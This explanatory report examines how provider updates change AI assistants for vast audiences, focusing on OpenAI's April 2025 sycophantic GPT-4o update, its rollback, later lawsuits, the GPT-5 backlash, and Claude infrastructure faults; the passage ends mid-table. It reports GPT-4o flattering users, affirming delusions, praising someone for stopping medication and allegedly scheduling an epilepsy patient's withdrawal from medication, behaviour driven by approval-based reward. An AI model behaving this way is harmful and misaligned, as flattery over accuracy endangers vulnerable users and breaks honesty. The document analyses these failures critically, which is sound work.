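# AI Model Updates That Change the Behaviour of an Assistant for Hundreds of Millions of Users at Once

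## How one update reaches every user

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Its provider, the company that makes it, runs it on its own computers, and people reach it through a website or an app. When the provider changes the assistant, the next person to type a question gets the changed version without installing anything. A model update is any change by the provider that alters how a deployed assistant answers, whether or not the model's name changes.

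The audience for such a change has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. By 29 September 2026 the company's figure was 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Google and Meta each claim about a billion users for their assistants, Gemini and Meta AI. Those counts are monthly, so they are not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly figure, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* also cautions.

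### The parts of a deployed assistant

Several components sit behind the chat window, and a provider can change each of them separately.

The central part of an assistant is the model, whose weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Changing them in a chosen direction generally means more training. Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns language and facts from a vast body of text. Post-training shapes its manner, values and refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does post-training. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, scores called reward signals are assigned to them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. One signal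 may track correctness, another safety, and another whether users liked the answer. How much the company counts each signal affects the model's behaviour. Teams test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into a single candidate. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT‑4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT.

Most of the other parts are quicker to change. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Because it is plain text, a provider can in principle rewrite it and deploy the new version within minutes. OpenAI changed the system prompt for GPT‑5.2 Instant in January 2026 to make the model more conversational, and listed the change in its *Model Release Notes* as a "Personality System Prompt Update". Anthropic also revises the prompt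 for its assistant, Claude, from time to time. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the text supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually and objectively, so a few sentences in the prompt already bear on how Claude handles contested subjects.

A router is software that decides which model answers a given message. In 2025 OpenAI used one to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That October, after retraining the faster GPT‑5 Instant to handle such conversations, OpenAI began sending many of them to that model instead. A company can also change an assistant's behaviour through settings, such as how long a reasoning model works before it replies. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT‑5.2 Thinking and,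 by accident, a third, which it restored on 4 February. The model's name stayed the same throughout.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that screen messages or answers for signs of danger. A new classifier needs training, but the threshold at which it intervenes is a setting. Memory is a store of notes about the user from earlier chats, which the software gives the model along with the new question. Search supplies web pages in a similar way, so the choice of sources can strongly affect the answer. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that in November 2026 the company released healthcare versions of its models that search a dedicated index of medical sources. A provider could use the same method to change which news outlets an assistant reads before it answers a political question, without changing the weights or the system prompt.

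### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is a version of a model that does not change after release. An alias is a model name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. Both matter mainly to developers, whose software sends text to the model and receives answers through an API.

Developers have a practical reason to want a fixed version of a model, because even a slight change in the form of its answers can break software that depends on it. OpenAI's documentation page *chat-latest* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". The chat-latest alias instead points to the latest model in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI moved it to a newer snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, each time recommending other models for finished products. An earlier alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, pointed to whichever snapshot of GPT‑4o was then in ChatGPT.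 The documentation lists no dated version under chat-latest, so researchers have no obvious way to freeze the model that ChatGPT's users are talking to this week and test it again next month.

App users have even less control. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT‑5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations with them continued automatically on newer models. Subscribers sometimes get advance warning, such as the 90 days' notice OpenAI gave paying users in May 2026 before it retired a model called o3. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT‑4o and several other models from ChatGPT but kept them available to developers through the API.

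The developer's protection is incomplete, however. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change weights, safety policies and the systems that serve the model while the address to which developers send requests stays the same. Some of these are silent updates, which change users' answers without the provider publicly disclosing the change for a named version and date. They thought they might have seen one when a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day and the next day's version failed a test. That is thin evidence, since they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another, and they used Claude's web interface, which shows no fixed version number. A clearer example of models changing under the same names came on 25 September 2026, when OpenAI repaired a fault in how GPT‑6 Sol and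 GPT‑6 Luna took in images. It recommended that developers whose products handle images run their tests again. Providers also eventually retire old versions. In August 2026, OpenAI gave developers six months to stop using four speech-transcription models.

### Rollout, A/B test and rollback

Before a change reaches users, it passes through a release pipeline of people, code and approvals. Near the end, the provider usually runs an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing them with users of the old one. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of people and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These all measure whether people like the new version, so a political tilt that users liked or did not notice could pass such a test.

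If the results look good, the provider rolls out the update to users, all at once or in stages. Stages give the provider time to stop if something goes wrong, though they can be short. The rollout of the flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025 took two days. Training a new model is slow, but once the new weights exist, releasing them mostly involves routing users' requests to the new model.

A rollback returns users to an earlier version. In the April case, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to soften the problem, then began a full rollback on the Monday, which took around 24 hours. In June 2025 the company also reversed an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because its automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. Such flags are suited to detecting harmful content, but it is much less clear that they would detect a set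 of polite, well-argued answers that all leaned the same way. A rollback also only affects answers to future questions, so it does not correct advice people have already received.

### How far "everyone at once" holds

Users rarely all switch to the same new version at once. The release of 7 October 2026 shows the usual divisions. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, people on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans began to receive GPT‑6 Sol in the chat tab that day, though the timing for Enterprise customers depended on their own administrators. People on the Free plan and the Go subscription were to get a different model, GPT‑6 Luna, from the following day. Pro's most intensive reasoning option stayed on a third model, GPT‑6 Astra, and the models in Work and Codex, ChatGPT's sections for longer tasks and programming, did not change.

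Access to an update can also depend on location. When OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called dots, in September 2026, it left out Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Changes to an app also may not reach the developer interface. For example, Anthropic's revisions to the system prompt in Claude's apps do not apply to its API. Even within the apps, the core prompt that Anthropic publishes is for some chats with web search off, and other chats use different versions.

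Despite these divisions, "at once" is a fair description if it means a large majority of users over a day or several days, because the groups are so unequal in size. More than 100 million of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), so roughly nine in ten pay nothing. If those December figures are a fair guide to October, the Free plan alone put about a billion people on a single default model within a few days.

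### One adviser with a thousand clients

Even if an assistant errs no more often than human advisers do, its errors combine differently from theirs.

Suppose 1,000 people in a town each want advice on a contested question with two sides, A and B. Each person goes to a different adviser, and each adviser is equally likely to lean towards A or B, independently of the others. About 500 people will then hear advice that leans towards A. The standard deviation is about 16, so in roughly 95 out of 100 such towns the number will fall between 469 and 531. In a second town, all 1,000 people consult the same adviser, who is also equally likely to lean either way. Each person still has a 50% chance of hearing advice that leans towards A, but now all 1,000 will hear advice that leans the same way.

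Real advisers are seldom independent, because they attend the same schools and read the same newspapers. Statisticians describe this with a correlation $\rho$, which runs in this example from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If each adviser's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and averages zero over the long run, the average error across $n$ advisers has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

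With 1,000 independent advisers, the typical size of the average error is about 3% of one adviser's error. If the correlation between their errors is only 0.1, it is about 32%, and at a correlation of 1 it is 100%. Human advisers' errors are already correlated to some degree, so their advice can be collectively wrong too, and often is. A single dominant assistant pushes the correlation between errors in the advice people receive closer to 1.

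The same prompt can produce different answers, and memory and personal settings add more variety. One can model each answer's slant as $b + e$, where $b$ is the slant common to all answers and $e$ is specific to that conversation. Over many conversations the $e$ terms largely cancel and $b$ remains. So $b$ can be too small for any one user to notice against the ordinary variation and still account for nearly all of the average effect across a billion users. Experiments are needed to find out how much such a slant would change anyone's opinion.

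Having a single source also makes a second opinion less useful. A client who doubts an adviser can usually ask a neighbour who sees a different one, but if both see the same adviser, their agreement tells neither very much. The advantage is that a provider can correct one adviser in a day, which nobody could do for a thousand, provided someone notices the error and wants to fix it. After the April 2025 rollback, OpenAI wrote that it had a responsibility to adjust with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

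### What counts as a slant

A slant is a consistent tilt in an assistant's answers towards one side of a contested question. A single lopsided answer is not enough, because it may be chance. An assistant that always gives the same date for a battle is not slanted either, because the date is not contested. No definition will settle people's disagreements about which questions are contested.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Unlike a slant, it changes direction depending on who is asking. If a supporter and an opponent of a new tax each reveal their view and then ask whether the tax is a good idea, a sycophantic assistant tells the supporter yes and the opponent no, while a slanted one leans the same way with both. Across a population evenly divided on the tax, slanted answers would favour one side overall,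 while sycophantic answers would roughly balance in direction, though they might harden everyone's existing view.

Lower quality differs from slant because the mistakes of a model that has become careless don't consistently favour one side. Tone may change without changing the substance, as OpenAI presumably intended in March 2026 when it reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT‑5.3 Instant. Still, slant is harder to distinguish from tone than from the other kinds of change. An assistant that writes warmly about one party's proposals and coolly about another's is slanted even if every fact is right. So is one that refuses requests from one side more often than equivalent requests from the other.

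Measuring an assistant's political slant in absolute terms requires an agreed neutral point, and most political questions have none. Measuring whether an update has shifted the slant is a little easier, because researchers can ask the old and new versions the same questions many times and check whether the average answer has moved towards one side, without first deciding what the neutral answer is.

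## The flattering GPT‑4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within five days. Few accidental changes to an assistant have left as much evidence of what happened inside the provider. OpenAI published accounts on 29 April and 2 May. Seven months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) published a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which they interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. The company and the employees broadly agree on the dates and the main cause, but they differ on how clearly staff had warned of the problem beforehand.

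### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on X that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the company mentioned changes to how the model saved memories, better performance in science and mathematics, and a more active role in steering conversations, but published no detailed list of changes.

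Users complained the same Friday. According to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here’s why* (2025), one user wrote on X that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and said he would fix it. The word "lately" suggests that this user had noticed the habit before that day's version arrived. Over the weekend, dozens of people posted examples on Reddit and X.

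OpenAI's staff spent those two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that day Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated* puts that post about 48 hours after the announcement. The company changed the system prompt the same night. On Monday the ChatGPT teams gathered in an improvised war room in San Francisco and started the full rollback, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Free users had the earlier version back overnight, and Altman said paying users would get it later on Tuesday.

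The published accounts give days but almost no clock times, so the intervals below are in calendar days.

| Event | Date | Days after the rollout began | Days after the rollout finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user complains of a "yes-man" and Altman concedes the point | Friday 25 April | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong | Sunday 27 April | 3 | 2 |
| OpenAI changes the system prompt | Sunday 27 April, late at night | 3 | 2 |
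| OpenAI completes the rollback | Tuesday 29 April | 5 | 4 |

Two days passed between Altman's first concession and the first mitigation, although a prompt change is quick to make. OpenAI presumably spent most of that time deciding whether users were complaining about a real fault or a matter of taste.

The prompt change alone could not fix the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, pointed out that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behavior is in the weights and prompting alone cannot easily remove it. In a note on OpenAI's first statement, the developer Simon Willison suspected that the company had deleted the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote.

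### How training produced the flattery

The April update combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so a model trained to earn thumbs-up learns to agree. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May, the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

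A small example with invented numbers shows how changes can be harmless one at a time and harmful together. Suppose the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the total scores are

$$\text{candid} = 0.8 - 0.3w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

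The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once $w$ passes about 0.43. Suppose three separate changes each shift 0.15 of the weight away from the primary signal. A team that tests any one of them alone sees the candid answer win comfortably, by 0.755 to 0.56. With all three in place, the flattering answer wins by 0.68 to 0.665. Many rounds of training can turn even this small lead into a habit of flattery.

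OpenAI has not published its real weights, and fresher data or a better memory would act less directly than the changes in this example. The company called its explanation an early assessment. For example, it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a simpler explanation. They said the teams examined what had gone into the update on the Monday and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

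It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as something it ordinarily uses to teach its models. Three days later, it called this feedback "an additional reward signal" that the update had introduced. Both can be true if earlier models learned from the same feedback differently or to a lesser degree.

### Why no check stopped it

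By OpenAI's description, a candidate model went through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test.

The offline evaluations are sets of test questions that staff run before any user sees the model. They cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results for the April candidate generally looked good. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as models mirroring their users and people relying on them emotionally, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The gap was avoidable, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models' behaviour, already had a rule against sycophancy, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

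OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on what a malicious user might get from the model. Staff also tested its answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. These tests were unlikely to catch flattery, because a model that praises a bad business plan does not help an attacker or give obviously dangerous instructions. OpenAI also evaluated models for deception and hallucination (inventing false facts), but mainly to track progress over time. It reserved its most thorough testing, including attempts by outside testers to provoke bad behaviour, for the most capable models and risky new kinds of product, and a personality change in an existing model counted as neither.

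OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but that they were more concerned about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, called Model Behavior, objected that the candidate was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test record. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI's own staff had correctly identified the problem before launch, and the company gave their warning less weight than its usage figures.

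Those figures came from the A/B test. Engineers had made many versions of the update, narrowed them down to a handful based on intelligence and safety scores, and then tested those on some users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Flattery raised both the thumbs ratings used in training and the results of the A/B test. People rate an answer partly on how useful it is and partly on how pleasant it is to read, and flattery makes an answer more pleasant even when it makes the answer worse. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, chose among the finished candidates partly by approval, and then took approval as the evidence that the chosen candidate was ready. The A/B test was not an independent check, because training had already pushed the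 model to do well on much the same measure. Even without the thumbs signal, picking the best-liked of several candidates would have tended to favour the most flattering one.

A spokeswoman told the reporters that OpenAI counts return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. Often they surely are, but the count also rises when people return for the compliments. To separate the two, the company would have needed a measure that flattery does not improve, such as having reviewers from outside the conversation grade the same answers for accuracy.

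OpenAI had to choose between good numbers and its testers' unease, and it launched. In May it called this "the wrong call".

### What the model told people

Most of the examples that circulated that weekend were comic. The Star reports that when a user asked, in a deliberately misspelled message, how his intelligence compared with other people's, ChatGPT estimated his IQ at 130 to 145. When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift, ChatGPT called the idea "genius" and, by his account, advised him to invest $30,000 in it.

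Other replies were more worrying. techyes, in what appears to be a copy of a Verge report, describes a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Another user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through phone calls, and the model answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) mentions an answer that appeared to reassure someone who had saved a toaster at the cost of three cows and two cats.

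These screenshots are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way. People post the most extreme answers they get, and some write prompts to provoke them. When an editor at The Verge typed in the message about medication, GPT‑4o's reply was more measured. The difference could have been due to chance, information stored about the first user, or a fix OpenAI had already made. OpenAI's description is better evidence, since the company could see far more conversations than outsiders and had no reason to exaggerate. It said the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it acknowledged concerns about mental health. It did not say how many people had received such answers.

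### What OpenAI promised

In its statement of 29 April, OpenAI said it would steer the model away from sycophancy in training and in the system prompt, let more users test versions before release, and offer a choice of default personalities. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate feedback. That may help less than it seems, because the people who tried HH came back more often, and users attached to an admiring assistant may report being satisfied for months.

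The commitments of 2 May went further. OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems of behaviour, including personality, deception and reliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the release process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
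- in some cases, let volunteers try a version in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- check more rigorously whether models followed the Model Spec;
- announce updates to ChatGPT's models proactively, whether "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's promise to announce updates matters most to people outside the company. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and that its release notes had included too little information. Before April, it had told users that it could not yet describe such changes in detail. According to The Decoder's summary of that earlier position, researchers lacked good methods for tracking small improvements at scale, and the company regarded its updates as "artisanal" work by many people. In making the new promise, OpenAI reversed this position without saying whether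 anyone had found such methods.

OpenAI also worded the commitment in two ways. In one passage it said it would communicate about updates whether subtle or not. In another it said it would "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully alter how people interact with ChatGPT, which leaves the company to judge what is meaningful. Neither version would have helped much in April. OpenAI could have announced every ingredient of HH without listing flattery as a known limitation, because it had not accepted that flattery was one. Its release notes from late 2026 would show whether it has kept the promise.

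The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Why users caught it

This story can seem reassuring. A faulty update passed every internal check, but the public noticed at once and the company corrected it within days. The Star's report praises how quickly Altman picked up a complaint on a Friday and had a first fix out by Sunday. On this view, hundreds of millions of users serve as a safety check, with far more people than any company could hire.

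But users could catch this fault because one absurd answer was enough to reveal it, and anyone could produce another by asking ChatGPT whether they were a genius. The flattery also irritated the people who complained, though they were not typical users. The A/B testers had liked HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was OpenAI's "most vocal users" who hated it. Part of the explanation may be that testers saw only their own conversations, where a compliment can pass for a personal judgement. On social media, people could see that everyone was getting the same compliments, which made them less meaningful.

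ChatGPT had already shown a milder form of the same fault for about four weeks. eWeek traces the problem to an update of 27 March, and Altman's reference to "the last couple of" updates also suggests that it began before the April one. In March, Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users were delighted, so they did not press for a rollback. OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

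The rollback left a milder sycophancy in place. OpenAI returned users to the March version, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been the default for about a month before the April update, which lasted five days, and it was the default again for perhaps three months afterwards, until GPT‑5 replaced GPT‑4o in August. OpenAI may have adjusted the model during those months.

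That comparison is strong evidence against the reassuring view. People reacted to a sudden increase in flattery and were satisfied when the model returned to a level they were used to. A modest political slant would be even harder to notice, because individual answers need not look absurd and many users would agree with them.

The extent of the harm from the milder version is much less certain. The Times reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters could not compare these people with similar people who had not used it. After GPT‑5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people at 800 million weekly users. Some would have shown such signs with any assistant or with none. Controlled experiments give firmer evidence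 on the narrower question of how sycophancy affects people's opinions and judgement.

### The lawsuits over GPT‑4o

Users and their families, and later several US states, have taken the question to court. Their cases help date the behaviour, because several of the events they describe happened well outside the five days of the April update.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before the rollout of the HH update began, according to Carrier Management (2025). His parents sued OpenAI that August and blamed, among other things, GPT‑4o's tendency towards sycophancy, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to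 Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The earliest conversations are in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). Lines, who has bipolar disorder, told GPT‑4o on 1 March 2025 that he believed he was "the son of man". When he worried that this might be a delusion, the model allegedly called it a "powerful spiritual awakening" and told him that doubt was part of the journey. He attempted suicide on 28 March. If the excerpts are accurate and fairly chosen, GPT‑4o was affirming a delusion almost four weeks before the 27 March update, so some of the problem predates that version too.

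Other lawsuits concern deaths long after the rollback. One involves a man in Greenwich, Connecticut, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI "deliberately engineered" GPT‑4o to be emotionally expressive and sycophantic, Fortune reported. Another involves Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026. Her parents say GPT‑4o designed a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and praised her for refusing a blood test that might have revealed her falling drug levels, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. It withdrew GPT‑4o from the app the day after she died.

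Florida's attorney general filed the first state suit against OpenAI on 1 June 2026, describing sycophancy as a "design feature" (Florida Attorney General, 2026). Later that month, 42 states demanded records from the company on subjects including sycophancy (eWeek, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Eight more states sued on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to manipulate users and make them dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California's courts are handling many of the private suits together; there were at least 18 by June.

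Lines's lawyers and, as PPC Land notes, Florida's both quote OpenAI's admission that GPT‑4o had "skewed" towards answers that were overly supportive but disingenuous. The admission was about the April update, which Lines never used before his suicide attempt. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates extends the admission back to 27 March, but no further. For anything earlier, the plaintiffs have to rely on the conversations.

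Plaintiffs who claim that the sycophancy was deliberate also have to prove intent, and what is publicly known about the April update fits negligence better. OpenAI does not seem to have set out to make the model flatter users, but after its own specialists told it that something was wrong, it chose the version that brought people back most often. A court may treat that choice severely, but it would still have to decide whether the flattery caused a particular death, which OpenAI disputes.

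## GPT-5's launch and Claude's faults in 2025

GPT‑4o remained ChatGPT's default for three months after the April rollback. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT‑5, and users objected within hours. That month, three technical faults were making some of Claude's answers worse. Claude's users complained, but Anthropic did not finish finding and fixing the faults until mid-September.

### GPT‑4o disappears and comes back

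GPT‑4o had been the default for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI gave people no time to prepare for its removal. Accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT‑5, and old GPT‑4o conversations then opened in the new model (Willison, 2025).

Complaints about GPT-5 filled ChatGPT's main Reddit forum almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. By the next day, MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Users Can Keep Using GPT-4o After Complaints About GPT-5* (2025) had listed the main ones: GPT-5 lacked personality, its replies were too short, it failed at tasks the old model could do, and people reached their usage limits too quickly. Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some users had treated the older models as therapists, friends or romantic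 partners.

Part of what users noticed at GPT‑5's launch was a fault in its router, which OpenAI called the autoswitcher and which decided how much reasoning a message needed. In a post on 8 August that Willison reproduced, Altman wrote that the autoswitcher had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT‑5 seem "way dumber". So on the first day users were judging a new model, the loss of their old one and a broken router all at once. They were right that something had got worse, but they could not tell which of the three was responsible.

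On 8 August, about a day after the launch, Altman promised to bring GPT‑4o back for Plus subscribers. They got it back over the weekend, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025). By 12 August every paying user had it in the model menu by default, and VentureBeat reports that OpenAI also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes for GPT‑5. Free users did not get GPT‑4o back. On 15 August OpenAI announced that it had made GPT‑5 warmer because users had found it too formal.

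### Who protested, and about what

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English posts on X under the protest hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT‑4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT‑4o, "he's not Rui".

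Lai also found that posts describing a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to include a complaint about rights, such as consent or a say in decisions (28% against 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. This suggests people objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to the new model. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference comes largely from 31 posts with words such as "forced", about half of which also included a complaint about rights. Part of the link may just be vocabulary, since someone who writes "forced" is already close to writing about consent.

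Wu collected far more posts: 61,846 in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting rose and fell with OpenAI's decisions. Among posts that made an explicit demand, 46% asked for accountability, such as disclosing and explaining major changes, and 42% asked OpenAI to keep or restore GPT‑4o. The small gap between those two figures means little, because Wu used a language model to sort the posts and has not yet checked how it sorted the demands against human coders.

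Both samples come from a small and unusually committed group. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Neither study can show what the hundreds of millions of other users thought of the switch, or whether most noticed it.

Noticing a change is also easier than identifying it. Protesters called GPT‑4o's successors "cold" and "robotic". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes that description. Users may have mistaken a change in style or caution for a loss of empathy.

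### GPT‑4o's retirement

When Altman restored GPT‑4o, he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT‑4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT‑4o's conversational style. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o on a given day, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Only paying users could choose the model, so the share was bound to be small, but it could still amount to several hundred thousand people.

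The February protest was larger than the August one, at least by Wu's count of posts, but this time OpenAI did not give way. In August the company had surprised users who relied on its default model, but by February it could point out that few still selected that model. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some of the remaining users tried to build their own versions.

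Developers could still reach GPT‑4o through the API, but not the version that ChatGPT's users had known. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a dated snapshot. As of August 2026 Wu had found none, and the most recent fixed version of GPT‑4o dated from November 2024. OpenAI removed the alias chatgpt‑4o‑latest, which had pointed to the later version, on 17 February 2026. Researchers who want to measure how sycophantic or politically slanted GPT‑4o was in the summer of 2025 now have to rely on conversations people saved at the time.

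### A different model in mid-conversation

Another dispute over GPT‑4o arose between its return and its retirement. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Late that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT‑4o began to complain that another model was answering some of their messages. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* objected to "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater".

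In a reply on X on 27 September, preserved by Willison, Nick Turley said OpenAI had started testing a "safety routing system" that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided separately for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder pointed out that "sensitive and emotional topics" covered much more than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's original announcement.

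The pseudonymous user lex-au (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, reported that ChatGPT was also diverting messages meant for GPT‑5 to an undocumented model called gpt‑5‑chat‑safety. No independent reviewer has checked that analysis. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), another user claimed to have screenshots of ordinary messages that the router had diverted, and accused OpenAI of doing it to save computing resources. The screenshots could show that the router was diverting messages it didn't need to, but they would not establish OpenAI's motive.

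The episode was almost a silent update. OpenAI had published its plan, but it confirmed that the system was running only after users had noticed it. Users could notice a change to single messages because they were in the middle of a conversation with a model whose manner they knew well. Someone who asks one question about an election and gets an answer from a different model has nothing to compare it with.

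### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced the decline in the quality of Claude's answers to the infrastructure that runs the models. Anthropic serves Claude on three types of hardware and sells it both directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A user who selects Sonnet 4, one of the Claude models, may therefore get an answer from any of several quite different systems.

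| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September, with the rollout to Anthropic's own platform complete by 16 September |
| Stray characters and errors appeared in answers | 25 August | Some to Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
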